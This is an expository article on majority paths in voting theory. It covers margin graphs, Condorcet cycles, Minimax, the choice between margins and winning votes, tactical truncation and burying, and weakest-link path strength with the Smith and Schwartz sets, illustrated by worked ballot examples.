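# Majority paths and the strength of pairwise defeats in weighted tournaments

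## From ranked ballots to a graph of majority wins

A majority path is a chain of candidates in an election in which each candidate beats the next head-to-head. Voting rules such as the Schulze method and Split Cycle use these chains to choose a winner when the head-to-head results form a cycle and every candidate loses to somebody. Majority paths are part of social choice theory, a field between economics and mathematics that studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision.

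The raw material is a set of ranked ballots. Each voter lists the candidates from best to worst; for now, assume that every list is complete and has no ties. Take any two candidates, x and y. Every ballot has one of them above the other, so the ballots already contain the result of a two-way contest between x and y, whether or not anyone ever holds one. If more voters rank x above y than y above x, then x *wins* against y, and y *loses* to x. To get the *margin* of x over y, count the voters who put x higher and subtract those who put y higher. A result of 60 to 40 is a margin of 20 for one side and −20 for the other. (There are other ways to measure the strength of a win, and they can disagree with the margin once voters may leave candidates tied or unranked.)

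### The 21-voter example

Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, begins his worked examples with an election in which 21 voters rank four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 8 | a, c, d, b |
| 2 | b, a, d, c |
| 4 | c, d, b, a |
| 4 | d, b, a, c |
| 3 | d, c, b, a |

The 8 voters in the first row, the 2 in the second and the 4 in the fourth rank a above c, which makes 14. The other 7 rank c above a, so a beats c by 14 to 7, a margin of 7. The table below shows the same count for every pair. Each entry is the number of voters who rank the row's candidate above the column's candidate.

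| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| b | 13 | – | 6 | 2 |
| c | 7 | 15 | – | 12 |
| d | 11 | 19 | 9 | – |

Each cell and its mirror image across the diagonal add up to 21, and the difference between them is the margin. The six pairs give six wins, written here with an arrow from winner to loser followed by the margin: d→b 17, c→b 9, a→c 7, b→a 5, c→d 3 and d→a 1. The *margin graph* of the election has a point for each candidate and an arrow for each win, labeled with its margin. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) calls essentially the same object a weighted tournament, as if the candidates were teams that had all played one another.

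### Condorcet winners, Condorcet losers and cycles

A candidate who wins against every other candidate is the *Condorcet winner*, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about such comparisons in 1785. A candidate who loses to every other is the *Condorcet loser*. Some voting theorists think the choice is clear whenever a Condorcet winner exists, but voting systems in use can elect someone else. In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) cite the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. The ballots showed that majorities preferred Andy Montroll to each of his rivals, but the city's instant-runoff count, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, elected Bob Kiss.

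The 21-voter example has no Condorcet winner, because a loses to b and d, b loses to c and d, c loses to a, and d loses to c. There is no Condorcet loser either, because each candidate also wins at least once.

The obstacle is a *majority cycle*, in which a wins against c, c wins against b, and b wins against a. No voter's own ranking is circular. Each of the 21 voters agrees with exactly two of the three wins, but voters differ on which two, so a majority still supports every win (14, 15 and 13 voters respectively). The example contains two further cycles, a→c→d→a and a→c→d→b→a. All three cycles include a→c, because a's only win is against c.

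Large elections rarely lack a Condorcet winner. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, found one election without a Condorcet winner among 364 in one database and two among 458 in another, where elections in both averaged tens of thousands of voters. A 2007 council election in Glasgow and a 2021 one in Minneapolis are examples. Small elections lack a Condorcet winner more often. In two databases averaging 9 and 27 voters per election, 205 of 974 elections and 6,050 of 22,477 had none, although in groups that small, exact ties between two candidates will account for some of the cases.

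### Wins and defeats

Ruling out every candidate who loses a head-to-head contest can leave nobody to elect, as Holliday and Pacuit point out. This happens in the 21-voter example.

Candidate x has a *win* against y when more voters rank x above y than y above x. Whether x *defeats* y also depends on the voting rule, because a defeat means that x keeps y out of the set of winners. A rule that can handle cycles cannot count every win as a defeat, and rules differ over which wins they exclude. Some rules also allow x to defeat y without a direct win. Holliday and Pacuit reject this, holding that every losing candidate must be defeated by someone and that x should defeat y only if x has a win against y. The literature doesn't use the two words consistently (Schulze, for example, calls every lost comparison a defeat), so readers of the original papers need to check which sense is meant.

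### From graphs back to ballots

Converting ballots to margins discards information, since many different sets of ballots produce the same margin graph. We can also ask whether every graph one might draw comes from some election.

The margins in an election are either all odd or all even. If k out of n voters rank x above y, the other n − k rank y above x, so the margin is k − (n − k) = 2k − n, which is odd when n is odd and even when n is even. Two candidates can therefore tie, and have no arrow between them, only when n is even.

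Debord proved in 1987 that there is no other restriction. In the form that Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Split Cycle*, give to the theorem, every graph that meets this condition is the margin graph of some set of ballots. The proof constructs the ballots, with a device that McGarvey had used in 1953 to show that any pattern of wins can occur if one ignores their sizes. Ding and colleagues set it out. Suppose that x should win against y by 2 and that every other pair should tie. Two voters are enough:

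- The first ranks x, then y, then the remaining candidates in alphabetical order.
- The second ranks the remaining candidates in reverse alphabetical order, then x, then y.

The two voters agree that x is above y and cancel out on every other pair of candidates. Further pairs of voters add margins in steps of 2, so one can build any graph with even margins. For odd margins, one can start from a single ballot, which gives each pair of candidates a margin of 1 in one direction or the other. The difference between these margins and the target margins is always even, so more pairs of voters can make it up.

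Debord's theorem lets a theorist state an example as a graph and leave out the ballots. This works only for voting rules that depend solely on margins. It doesn't work for plurality voting or instant runoff, because both depend on how many first places each candidate has.

For complete rankings, Ding and colleagues proved that a rule depends on margins alone exactly when it meets two conditions. First, if two voters both rank x immediately above y, the result must be the same whichever of them swaps the two. Instant runoff can fail this condition, because a swap at the top of a ballot may change who is eliminated first, while the same swap lower down does not. Second, adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings must not change the result. The second condition is easier to dispute, as they acknowledge, because someone could read a pair of opposite rankings as mild support for the candidates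 in the middle of both lists over the polarizing ones at the ends.

### Minimax and Condorcet's proposal

The simplest repair for cycles is *minimax*, a rule that dates back to papers by Simpson in 1969 and Kramer in 1977. It elects the candidate whose worst loss is smallest. A Condorcet winner has no losses and so always wins. In the 21-voter example, the candidates compare as follows.

| Candidate | Losses | Worst loss |
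|---|---|---|
| a | to b by 5, to d by 1 | 5 |
| b | to d by 17, to c by 9 | 17 |
| c | to a by 7 | 7 |
| d | to c by 3 | 3 |

Minimax elects d, and there is a good case for this choice. Holliday and Pacuit (2023) note in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* that the Minimax winner needs the fewest extra voters to become a Condorcet winner. Four new voters who rank d first would turn d's loss to c into a win by 1 and leave d with no losses. Candidate a would need six, c eight and b eighteen. Schulze attributes the rule's long popularity to a related idea, that a good rule overrules as few voters as possible. If d wins, the largest group of voters who preferred the same rival to d numbers 12. For a, c and b, the figures are 13, 14 and 19.

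Condorcet's own proposal of 1785 was similar. He treated each majority win as a proposition, such as "a is better than c", and a cycle as a set of propositions that cannot all be true together. Goto, Nakada and Fujishige (2026), in *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set*, quote his instruction to throw out, one after another, "the propositions which have the smaller plurality" and accept the system that remains. With three candidates in a cycle, this agrees with Minimax, because each candidate loses exactly once and removing the smallest win leaves the candidate who lost that contest with no losses.

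With four candidates, the instruction is less clear. In the 21-voter example, deleting wins from the smallest up removes d→a and then c→d, which leaves d with no losses. Stopping here elects d, as Minimax does. But the cycle a→c→b→a remains, and Condorcet asked for a consistent system, so b→a must be deleted too. Then a has no losses either, and the three remaining wins (d→b, c→b and a→c) do not settle whether a or d comes first. Scholars still disagree about what Condorcet intended. One well-known reading, by Young in 1988, treats the proposal as a search for the ranking most likely to be correct given the votes.

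### A winner who loses to everyone

Minimax runs into more serious trouble in a different four-candidate election. Let a win against b by 7, b against c by 5, and c against a by 3, and let d lose to each of the three by 1. All the margins are odd, so by Debord's theorem suitable ballots exist. The construction above produces a set of 15:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | a, b, c, d |
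| 3 | d, c, a, b |
| 2 | b, c, a, d |
| 2 | d, a, b, c |
| 2 | c, a, b, d |
| 2 | d, b, c, a |

The worst losses are 3 for a, 7 for b, 5 for c and 1 for d, so Minimax elects d. Yet d is the Condorcet loser, and 8 of the 15 voters rank d last. This can happen only with four or more candidates. With three, if one loses to both others, then either one of those two is the Condorcet winner or they tie, and in both cases Minimax elects from that pair.

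Electing d can be defended to some extent. The other 7 voters all rank d first, giving d more first places than anyone else, and two more such voters would make d the Condorcet winner. But the same ballots support the main complaints about Minimax that Schulze collects from the literature. J. H. Smith objected that the rule can elect someone from outside the top group, here a, b and c, each of whom beats everyone outside it. Saari objected that the rule can elect the same candidate when every ballot is reversed. If all 15 voters reverse their ballots here, d wins every comparison by 8 to 7 and Minimax elects d again, so the rule picks d as both the best and the worst candidate. Tideman worried about the nomination of near-duplicates. Without b and c in the race, a would have beaten d by 8 to 7. Instead, a loses because two candidates entered whom every voter places on the same side of d as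 a.

Holliday and Pacuit use a graph of this shape to locate the fault. The voters' majorities are incoherent about a, b and c, but not about d, whose three losses are narrow and lie in no cycle. Since d wins against nobody, no chain of wins leads from d back to any of the others. Candidate a has a larger loss, by 3 to c, but a wins against b by 7 and b wins against c by 5, so a chain of wins leads from a back to c, and each win in it is larger than a's loss. Minimax compares only the largest losses, 3 for a and 1 for d, and ignores the chain. Condorcet's instruction, taken literally, has the same fault, because it deletes d's three losses before it deletes any win in the cycle.

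## Measuring the strength of a single win

A rule that compares chains of wins needs a way to determine which of two wins is stronger. Margins were enough in the 21-voter example, where every voter ranked every candidate. But many real ballots are incomplete, because a voter lists only one favorite or ranks two candidates equally. Schulze assumes that a voter prefers every listed candidate to every unlisted one and is indifferent among the unlisted ones.

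The *support* of a win of x against y is the number of voters who rank x above y, and its *opposition* is the number who rank y above x. A voter who is indifferent between x and y counts toward neither number. Either number can be calculated from the other only when ballots are complete. When they are incomplete, there are several ways to derive a single strength from the two.

### Four measures

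Schulze defines four:

| Measure | A win is stronger if it has | If two wins are equal on this |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | a larger difference, support minus opposition | they are equally strong |
| Ratio | a larger quotient, support divided by opposition | they are equally strong |
| Winning votes | more support | the one with less opposition is stronger |
| Losing votes | less opposition | the one with more support is stronger |

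(Ratio needs a special provision for unopposed wins, since one can't divide by zero. Among these, more support makes a win stronger, so 5–0 ranks above 3–0.)

The measures can disagree about which of two wins is stronger. A win by 60 to 40 has a larger margin than a win by 20 to 5 (20 against 15) and more winning votes (60 against 20), but the win by 20 to 5 has a larger ratio (4 against 1.5) and far fewer opposing votes (5 against 40).

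Schulze doesn't insist on any of the four. His method works with any consistent ordering of wins, ties and losses, and he adds three conditions where his proofs need them:

- *Positive responsiveness.* If support rises and opposition doesn't, or opposition falls and support doesn't, the win gets stronger.
- *Reversal symmetry.* If one result is stronger than another, then swapping support and opposition in both reverses their order. The bigger a win is for x, the worse the same contest is for y.
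- *Homogeneity.* Multiplying all the counts by the same number leaves the order unchanged, so only the proportions of the different ballots matter.

All four measures meet all three conditions. The table includes a tie-breaking column to satisfy the first. Support alone would rate 50–40 and 50–10 as equal, although the second win has 30 fewer opponents. Reversal symmetry makes all ties equally strong, because if a 5–5 tie were stronger than a 3–3 tie, swapping the sides would imply that it is also weaker. Together, the first two conditions place every win above every tie and every tie above every loss.

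Positive responsiveness also explains why the choice of measure makes no difference when all ballots are complete. With n voters and no indifference, a win with support s has opposition n − s. Of two wins, the one with more support therefore also has less opposition, so positive responsiveness makes it the stronger. In the 21-voter example, d→b is 19–2 and c→b is 15–6, so d→b is stronger by margin (17 against 9), ratio (9.5 against 2.5), winning votes and losing votes.

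### An election with incomplete ballots

Suppose that 90 voters choose among three candidates, and 25 of them list only one:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 25 | a, b, c |
| 22 | b, c, a |
| 18 | c, a, b |
| 5 | a only |
| 20 | b only |

There is a cycle:

| Win | Support–opposition | Margin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a→b | 48–42 | 6 | 1.14 |
| b→c | 67–18 | 49 | 3.72 |
| c→a | 40–30 | 10 | 1.33 |

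When three candidates form a cycle and no two wins are equally strong, Minimax and all the path-based rules elect the candidate whose one loss is the weakest. By margin and by ratio, the weakest win is a→b. It is also the weakest by losing votes, because it has the most opponents, 42. The rules therefore elect b under all three measures. By winning votes, the weakest win is c→a, with 40 supporters, so they elect a.

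The disagreement comes mostly from the 20 voters who listed only b. They do not rank c against a, so only 70 of the 90 voters take part in that contest. If each indifferent voter gave half a vote to each side, c would beat a by 50–40 and b would beat c by 69.5–20.5. Every contest would then add up to 90, all four measures would agree that a→b is the weakest win, and b would be elected under each of them. The margins would not change, so measuring by margin amounts to treating an indifferent voter as evenly split.

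Supporters of winning votes note that, in the same example, only 40 of the 90 voters back c→a, while more than half back a→b. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting. The incomplete case* (2009) uses this distinction to separate two readings of the Condorcet principle. On the majority reading, a candidate wins if more than half of all voters prefer that candidate to each rival. On the margin reading, a candidate wins if, against each rival, more voters prefer the candidate than prefer the rival. The two readings coincide when ballots are complete. When ballots are incomplete, winning votes always ranks a win supported by more than half of the voters above one supported by less than half, but margins may not.

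### Arguments about what a blank means

*The Debian Voting System* gives a reason for counting only the winning side. Dropping a win from a cycle means ignoring the voters who supported it, so the rule should drop the win with the fewest supporters. Here that is c→a, with 40 supporters, rather than a→b, with 48. This extends an old idea, that a good rule overrules as few voters as possible, to incomplete ballots. But keeping a win overrules the voters who opposed it. Dropping a→b disappoints 48 voters and pleases 42, a net loss of 6, while dropping c→a disappoints 40 and pleases 30, a net loss of 10. If both groups count, the strength of a win should be measured by its margin.

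A second argument for margins rests on the condition that a ballot and its reverse should cancel out. Schulze proves that they do when his method uses margins, but they need not when it uses winning votes. Add 18 voters to the election above: nine who list only c, and nine who rank a and b level at the top with c below them. The result of c against a becomes 49–39 and that of b against c becomes 76–27, while a against b stays at 48–42. The margins are unchanged, but a→b now has the fewest winning votes, so the winner under winning votes changes from a to b. Ding and colleagues proved a converse that also covers incomplete ballots. A rule that uses only the head-to-head counts and the number of voters depends on margins alone exactly when its result never changes after adding a ballot together with its reverse, or a ballot that ranks everybody equal. The earlier objection to canceling opposite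 ballots still applies, and *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, which uses margins throughout, doesn't present results of this kind as settling the matter.

Ding and colleagues also point to a more concrete defect in the winning-votes version of Minimax. It violates *positive involvement*, the requirement that adding a voter who ranks the winner first should not make that winner lose. Suppose four voters rank c, a, b; three list only b; and two rank a, b, c. Then a beats b by 6–3, b beats c by 5–4, and c beats a by 4–2. Of these losses, a's has the least support, so winning votes elects a. If a tenth voter ranks a, c, b, the contest between b and c becomes a 5–5 tie. That leaves c with no losses, so Minimax elects c even though the added voter ranked a first.

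When Minimax uses margins, a winner a still wins after a new voter who ranks a first joins. The new ballot shrinks each of a's losses by 1 and can't shrink any rival's loss by more than that. Winning votes has no such guarantee because one ballot can change a loss's rating by more than 1. A 5–4 loss counts as 5, but one more ballot for the losing side makes it a tie, which doesn't count as a loss.

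### Woodall's plurality criterion

The best-known formal argument on the other side comes from Douglas Woodall, who proposed in the 1990s that a candidate should not win with fewer votes *in total* than some rival has *first* preferences. A candidate's total here is the number of voters who rank that candidate above at least one other. Schulze proves that his method meets this criterion with winning votes or losing votes. Margins can violate it, as in this election with 26 voters:

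| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 11 | a only |
| 10 | b, c |
| 5 | c only |

When a beats b by 11–10, b beats c by 10–5 and c beats a by 15–11, the choice of measure can elect any of the three candidates. The margins are 1, 5 and 4, so a→b is the weakest win and b is elected, even though only 10 voters mention b at all and 11 put a first. Ratio also elects b. Under winning votes, b→c is the weakest win and c is elected. Under losing votes, c→a is the weakest because it has the most opponents, 11, and a is elected.

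Winning votes rules b out because any chain of wins from b starts with a weaker win than a→b. Everyone who puts a first supports a→b, so that win has at least 11 supporters. Each of b's wins has at most 10, because only 10 voters place b above anybody. No chain from b back to a can therefore be as strong as a→b. Losing votes also rules b out, because any chain back to a must end with a weaker win than a→b. Every win against a has at least 11 opponents, while a→b has at most 10.

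Electing b here is hard to accept if a blank means "I don't want this person", since 16 of 26 voters left b off. It is easier to defend if a blank means plain indifference, since b lost to a by a single vote, beat c two to one, and would have been the Condorcet winner with two more supporting voters. The criterion is persuasive only if listing a candidate at all is a kind of approval, and a ranked ballot doesn't show whether voters meant it that way.

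### Truncating and burying

Much of the dispute is about tactical voting. A voter *truncates* a ballot by leaving off candidates despite having preferences among them. A voter *buries* a rival by ranking that rival lower than they sincerely would, usually below a candidate who seems harmless.

Truncation alone can make a Condorcet winner lose when strength is measured by margins. Suppose 45 voters rank a, b, c; 15 rank b, a, c; and 40 rank c, b, a. Then b beats a by 55–45 and c by 60–40. If the 45 list only a, their first choice, c beats b by 40–15. This creates a cycle in which b's win over a has the smallest margin, 10, so the rule sets it aside and elects a. Under winning votes, b still wins, because c's win over b has only 40 supporters and is the weakest of the three.

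Defenders of margins answer that the same 45 voters can still succeed under winning votes by voting even less sincerely. If they vote a, c, b, then c beats b by 85–15, all the ballots are complete again, and every measure elects a. On this view, winning votes only leads manipulators to bury instead of truncate. Supporters of winning votes reply that persuading thousands of people to rank a candidate they dislike above one they find acceptable is much harder than persuading them to stop after their first choice.

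Green-Armytage's 2004 paper *Cardinal-weighted pairwise comparison* gives an example of burying that he considered flagrant. Of 100 voters, 46 rank A, B, C; 44 rank B, A, C; 5 rank C, A, B; and 5 rank C, B, A. A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 51–49, and 90 voters put C last. If B's 44 supporters vote B, C, A instead, C beats A by 54–46. B still beats C by 90–10 and A still beats B, but A's win over B is the weakest of the three, so B is elected. Because all the ballots are complete, the strategy works equally well under margins and winning votes, and Green-Armytage treats the problem as common to both.

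Margins and winning votes differ in how A's supporters can defend themselves against burying. Suppose the 46 list only A. B's win against C shrinks to 44–10. By margin it is still much stronger than A's 51–49 win over B, so burying A still elects B. By winning votes, B's win over C is now the weakest, with 44 supporters against 51 and 54, so burying A elects C, the last choice of the voters who buried A. If nobody buries anyone, listing only A does no harm, because A still beats both rivals. To get the same deterrent under margins, most of A's supporters would have to rank C above B. If all of A's supporters ranked C above B and all of B's supporters ranked C above A, C would beat both and become the Condorcet winner.

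This is a good case for winning votes, but it depends on A's supporters hiding a real preference for B over C. In other elections, leaving candidates off can hurt the voters who do it. In the 90-voter election, the 20 voters who listed only b got a under winning votes. If ten of them had added c in second place and the other ten had added a, the win c→a would have risen from 40 supporters to 50, a→b would have become the weakest win, and b would have won. Those voters would therefore have gained by ranking a and c at random. Under margins, an even split changes nothing, so indifferent voters have no such reason to invent a preference. Invented preferences can do harm. If 30 voters are divided equally among three favorites, and all of them put the fourth candidate second because that name comes first on the ballot paper, the fourth candidate beats each favorite by 20–10.

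Green-Armytage's own remedy was to have voters also rate the candidates from 0 to 100. The rankings would still decide who wins each contest, but the strength of a win would be the sum of the rating gaps among the voters who agree with it. He leaves out the losing side's gaps because he wants to drop the win that matters least to voters, rather than the one where feeling is most evenly balanced. This resembles the reasoning behind winning votes. In his example, A's 46 supporters rate A 90 points above B, and the five voters who rank C, A, B rate A 50 points above B, so A's win has a strength of 46 × 90 + 5 × 50 = 4,390. Each voter can add at most 100 points in total to the wins in a three-way cycle, so 100 voters can add at most 10,000, and the weakest win can't exceed 3,333. A's win is therefore safe from burying. The drawbacks are a longer ballot and a new question about how honestly people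 would rate the candidates.

None of these examples is evidence of how voters actually behave. I don't think the tactical argument clearly favors either measure, because margins are more vulnerable to truncation, while winning votes gives voters reasons to rank candidates they would otherwise leave unranked.

 

### What adopted rules use

Debian, the volunteer project that develops the Linux operating system of the same name, uses winning votes. Under its constitution, one win is weaker than another if fewer voters support it, or if support is equal and more voters oppose it. This matches Schulze's definition, including the tie-breaker. The statutory rules Schulze proposes for organizations to copy, in an appendix to his paper, use margins. Both sets of rules treat unranked candidates as tied below the ranked ones, but the 90 ballots above would elect a under Debian's count (ignoring its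 extra "default option") and b under Schulze's proposed rules.

Other designers have mostly chosen margins. *Stable Voting* (2021) proposes a method of the same name that measures wins by margin as a matter of principle. The online polling service CIVS offers a version of Minimax that compares margins first and uses the ratio to separate equal margins, according to CIVS's *The Marquis de Condorcet*.

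The choice between margins and winning votes seems to have affected few elections, since it matters only when there is no Condorcet winner. Ding and colleagues compared the two versions of Minimax on elections without one, and found that they chose different winners in about 3% of cases in one collection of small polls and about 9% in the other. The versions also disagreed in two of the three political elections without a Condorcet winner. Using margins instead of winning votes would have elected Dornan instead of Flanagan in the Govan ward of Glasgow in 2007, and Arab instead of Worlobah in Ward 2 of Minneapolis in 2021.

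### Only the order matters

Once a measure has ordered the wins by strength, the rules in this family use only that order. Holliday, Mossé and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles*, make this explicit for Minimax, the Schulze method, Split Cycle and several related rules. They replace the table of margins with a ranking of all ordered pairs of candidates from strongest to weakest. The only constraint is Schulze's reversal symmetry, which requires that (a, b) rank above (c, d) exactly when (d, c) ranks above (b, a). The researchers also prove that every such ranking comes from some set of ballots.

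Minimax and the path-based rules depend only on the order of the wins by strength, because they compare strengths but never add them. The Kemeny–Young method does add them. It scores each possible ranking of the candidates by summing the margins of every candidate over everyone placed below, and picks the ranking with the highest score. In the 21-voter example, the best ranking is a, c, d, b, with a score of 30, followed by c, d, b, a with 28. If every margin except the largest rises by 2, the six wins measure 17, 11, 9, 7, 5 and 3. Their order is unchanged, so Minimax and the path-based rules elect the same candidates as before. But c, d, b, a now has the highest Kemeny–Young score, 34 to 32, so that method's winner changes from a to c.

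Ignoring the sizes of the wins makes it easier to prove things about these rules. Four candidates have six head-to-head contests. If there are no ties and no two wins are equally strong, there are 2⁶ ways to choose the winners and 720 ways to order the wins by strength, which gives 46,080 cases. A computer can test a claim about every such election, however many people vote, by going through these cases.

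## Majority paths and their weakest links

We can also use the strength order on single wins to rate chains of wins. A majority path from x to y is a chain of wins that starts with x, ends with y and includes no candidate twice. The shortest possible path is a single win, and with four candidates the longest has three wins.

The *path strength* is the strength of the weakest win on the path. Several paths may lead from x to y, and S(x,y) denotes the largest of their path strengths.

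In the 21-voter example, c loses to a by 7, but three majority paths lead from c to a:

| Path | Margins | Path strength |
|---|---|---|
| c→b→a | 9, 5 | 5 |
| c→d→a | 3, 1 | 1 |
| c→d→b→a | 3, 17, 5 | 3 |

So S(c,a) = 5. The longest path includes the largest win of the election, d's win over b by 17, but the path is no stronger than c's win over d, which is by only 3. The only path from a to c is the direct win, so S(a,c) = 7.

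S(x,y) is always the strength of some win, so it makes sense under all four measures of strength. The same quantity appears in the study of networks, where the capacity of a route depends on its narrowest segment. *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (Arora, Eppstein and Huynh, 2024) lists "widest path", "maximum capacity path" and "bottleneck longest path" among the names for this quantity.

A chain of wins can visit a candidate more than once, as c→b→a→c→d→a does with both c and a. Cutting out a loop removes wins and adds none, so the weakest win in the shortened chain is at least as strong as the weakest win in the original. Any chain with repetitions therefore contains a proper path that is at least as strong, and forbidding repeated candidates does not lower the strength of the strongest path.

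If no majority path leads from x to y, S(x,y) is 0. In the 15-voter election from the first section, d beats nobody, so S(d,a) = 0. Every win has a margin of at least 1, so even a weak path gives a higher S than no path.

### Paths through ties and losses

Schulze counts any list of distinct candidates as a path, even if it includes ties (margin 0) or losses (negative margins). Under this looser definition, d's direct loss to a by 7 to 8 in the 15-voter election counts as a path from d to a, with a strength of −1.

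The looser definition changes some path strengths, but when the strongest paths in each direction between two candidates are compared, it never changes which candidate has the stronger one. Goto and colleagues proved in June 2026 that Schulze's method therefore picks the same winners under either definition.

- If at least one of the two has positive strength, the stronger one consists entirely of wins and keeps its value under the strict definition. The other either consists of wins too and keeps its value, or has a strength of 0 or less and becomes 0. The comparison comes out the same.
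- If neither has positive strength, neither candidate wins against the other, so they tie. Both strengths are then 0 under either definition.

Goto and colleagues state the result for complete ballots. Arora and colleagues make the same observation about margins when voters may leave candidates unranked. The argument depends only on how wins, ties and losses rank against one another, which is the same under all four measures.

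It does not cover raw numbers of supporters when ballots are incomplete. Bubboloni and Gori (2016), in *The flow network method*, give an example with three teams. A and B beat each other once, A and C beat each other once, and C beat B in their only match. Two ballots, one listing only A and the other ranking C, B, A, would produce the same numbers. By raw counts, the chain B→A→C has strength 1, the same as C's direct win over B, so B and C tie. By margins, C→B is the only win, so C is ahead of B.

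### The threshold reading

S(x,y) has another description that often makes proofs easier. For any positive t, S(x,y) is at least t exactly when a chain of wins, each of strength t or more, leads from x to y. If S(x,y) is at least t, every win on the strongest path has strength at least t. Conversely, if such a chain exists, removing any loops leaves a path whose wins all have strength at least t.

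In the 21-voter example, we can find all the strengths from c by erasing wins in order, starting with the weakest. After we erase d→a, c can still reach everyone. Erasing c→d, with margin 3, puts d out of reach, so S(c,d) = 3. Erasing b→a, with margin 5, puts a out of reach, so S(c,a) = 5. Erasing a→c doesn't change which candidates c can reach, and erasing c→b leaves c with no wins, so S(c,b) = 9. In general, S(x,y) is the largest margin m for which the wins with margin at least m still connect x to y.

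The threshold reading gives a short proof of a useful inequality. For any three candidates,

S(x,z) ≥ the smaller of S(x,y) and S(y,z).

Let t be the smaller of the two numbers on the right. If t is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, a chain of wins of strength t or more leads from x to y, and another leads from y to z. Joining them gives a chain from x to z. This chain may visit someone twice, but removing any loops leaves a chain from x to z whose wins all have strength t or more, so S(x,z) is at least t.

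For example, S(d,b) = 17 and S(b,a) = 5, so S(d,a) must be at least 5, even though d beats a directly by only 1. The left side can also be larger than the right. S(c,d) = 3 and S(d,a) = 5 imply only that S(c,a) is at least 3, but S(c,a) is 5 because the best path from c to a avoids d.

Bubboloni and Gori call this inequality the Gomory–Hu condition, after a 1961 paper on network flows. It ensures that comparing the strongest paths in both directions, as the Schulze method does, never produces a new cycle.

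### The Smith and Schwartz sets

Paths are informative even without strengths. In the 15-voter election, knowing which candidates can reach which others is enough to identify a, b and c as the top group.

Such a group has two standard definitions. The *Smith set* is the smallest nonempty set of candidates who each beat everyone outside it. The *Schwartz set* contains every candidate x who has a majority path to each candidate with a majority path to x. In terms of strengths, x belongs if, for every y, S(x,y) is positive whenever S(y,x) is.

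*Characterizing Von Neumann-Morgenstern Stable Sets in Infinite Sets* (2026) defines the Schwartz set without paths, as the union of all minimal undominated sets. A set is undominated if nobody outside it beats anybody inside it, and minimal if no smaller nonempty set within it is also undominated. With finitely many candidates, this definition agrees with the one based on paths, because a minimal undominated set is then a group whose members can all reach one another and whom nobody else can reach.

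Without ties, the Smith and Schwartz sets are the same. There can't be two separate minimal undominated sets, because some member of one would beat some member of the other. So there is only one, and its members beat every candidate outside it. In the 21-voter example, it contains all four candidates because the cycle a→c→d→b→a passes through them all.

With ties, the Schwartz set can be smaller than the Smith set. In Bubboloni and Gori's three-team example, C beats B, and A ties with both. No team beats A or C, so both are in the Schwartz set. B is excluded because C has a path to B and B has none back. The Smith set contains all three teams. It can't be {C} because C only ties with A, and it can't be {A, C} because A only ties with B.

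The Smith and Schwartz sets differ in whether a tie connects two candidates. Goto and colleagues describe the Smith set as the candidates who can reach everybody. This description holds with ties if a path can cross a tie in either direction, so that B can reach C through A. For the Schwartz set, a path cannot cross a tie. The Schwartz set never contains anyone outside the Smith set, because every member of the Smith set beats every candidate outside it, and no path leads back in.

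*Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025) describes the Schulze method as a refinement of the rule that elects the whole Schwartz set, meaning that every Schulze winner belongs to that set. If x is outside the set, some y has a path to x but x has none back, so S(y,x) is positive, S(x,y) is 0, and x cannot win. The path strengths therefore only determine which members of the set win.

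Goto and colleagues recently also applied the Schwartz definition to a graph with an arrow from x to y whenever *at least one* voter prefers x to y. A Condorcet loser never belongs to the Schwartz set of the graph of wins, but it can belong to the Schwartz set of this graph, contrary to what they state. In the 15-voter election, 7 voters prefer d to a, so their graph has an arrow from d to a, and d belongs to its Schwartz set despite losing to everyone.

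### Why the weakest link?

If a path consisting of one win has the strength of that win, two fairly mild requirements imply that every path must be rated by its weakest win, even though this ignores the other wins on the path.

1. A path is never stronger than any of its wins.
2. Joining two paths never produces a path weaker than both of them.

The first requirement means that the rating can't exceed the strength of the weakest win. The second means that the rating can't fall below that strength, which we can see by building the path one win at a time.

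The case for the first requirement is that a path fails if any of its steps fails. The path c→d→b→a depends on c's win over d by 12 to 9. If two voters who rank c immediately above d swapped them, d would win by 11 to 10 and the path would disappear, however many voters prefer d to b. The second requirement is easier to dispute, since one could argue that every extra step adds some doubt.

A small cycle helps test the alternatives. Suppose p beats q by 10, q beats r by 8, and r beats p by 6. Each pair has a direct win in one direction and a two-step path in the other. The table gives the rating of the direct win first, then that of the return path.

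| Rating of a path | p→q or q→r→p | q→r or r→p→q | r→p or p→q→r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest win | 10 or 6 | 8 or 6 | 6 or 8 | p is ahead of both |
| Sum of margins | 10 or 14 | 8 or 16 | 6 or 18 | all three wins reversed |
| Product of margins | 10 or 48 | 8 or 60 | 6 or 80 | all three wins reversed |
| Weakest win divided by number of wins | 10 or 3 | 8 or 3 | 6 or 4 | all three wins stand |

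If coming out behind someone rules a candidate out, only the first rating leaves anyone to elect.

Adding margins violates the first requirement. A path's total grows with its length, so the two-step path beats the direct win in every pair, and q ranks above p even though p beats q by the largest margin. The ban on repeated candidates also becomes essential, because each extra trip around the cycle would add another 24 points. Multiplying margins has the same problems.

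Penalizing length violates the second requirement and has the opposite effect. Every direct win is stronger than the path that should counter it, so the cycle remains. In the 21-voter example, dividing each path's strength by its number of wins changes none of the six head-to-head results, and each candidate still loses to another.

One can also penalize longer paths by multiplying the vote shares of their wins, as if each share were the chance that the win is right. With 40 voters, the three wins in the small cycle have shares of 62.5%, 60% and 57.5%. The best return path scores 0.625 × 0.6 = 37.5%, so again all three wins stand. Multiplying also treats the wins as independent judgments, which is doubtful when the same voters make all of them.

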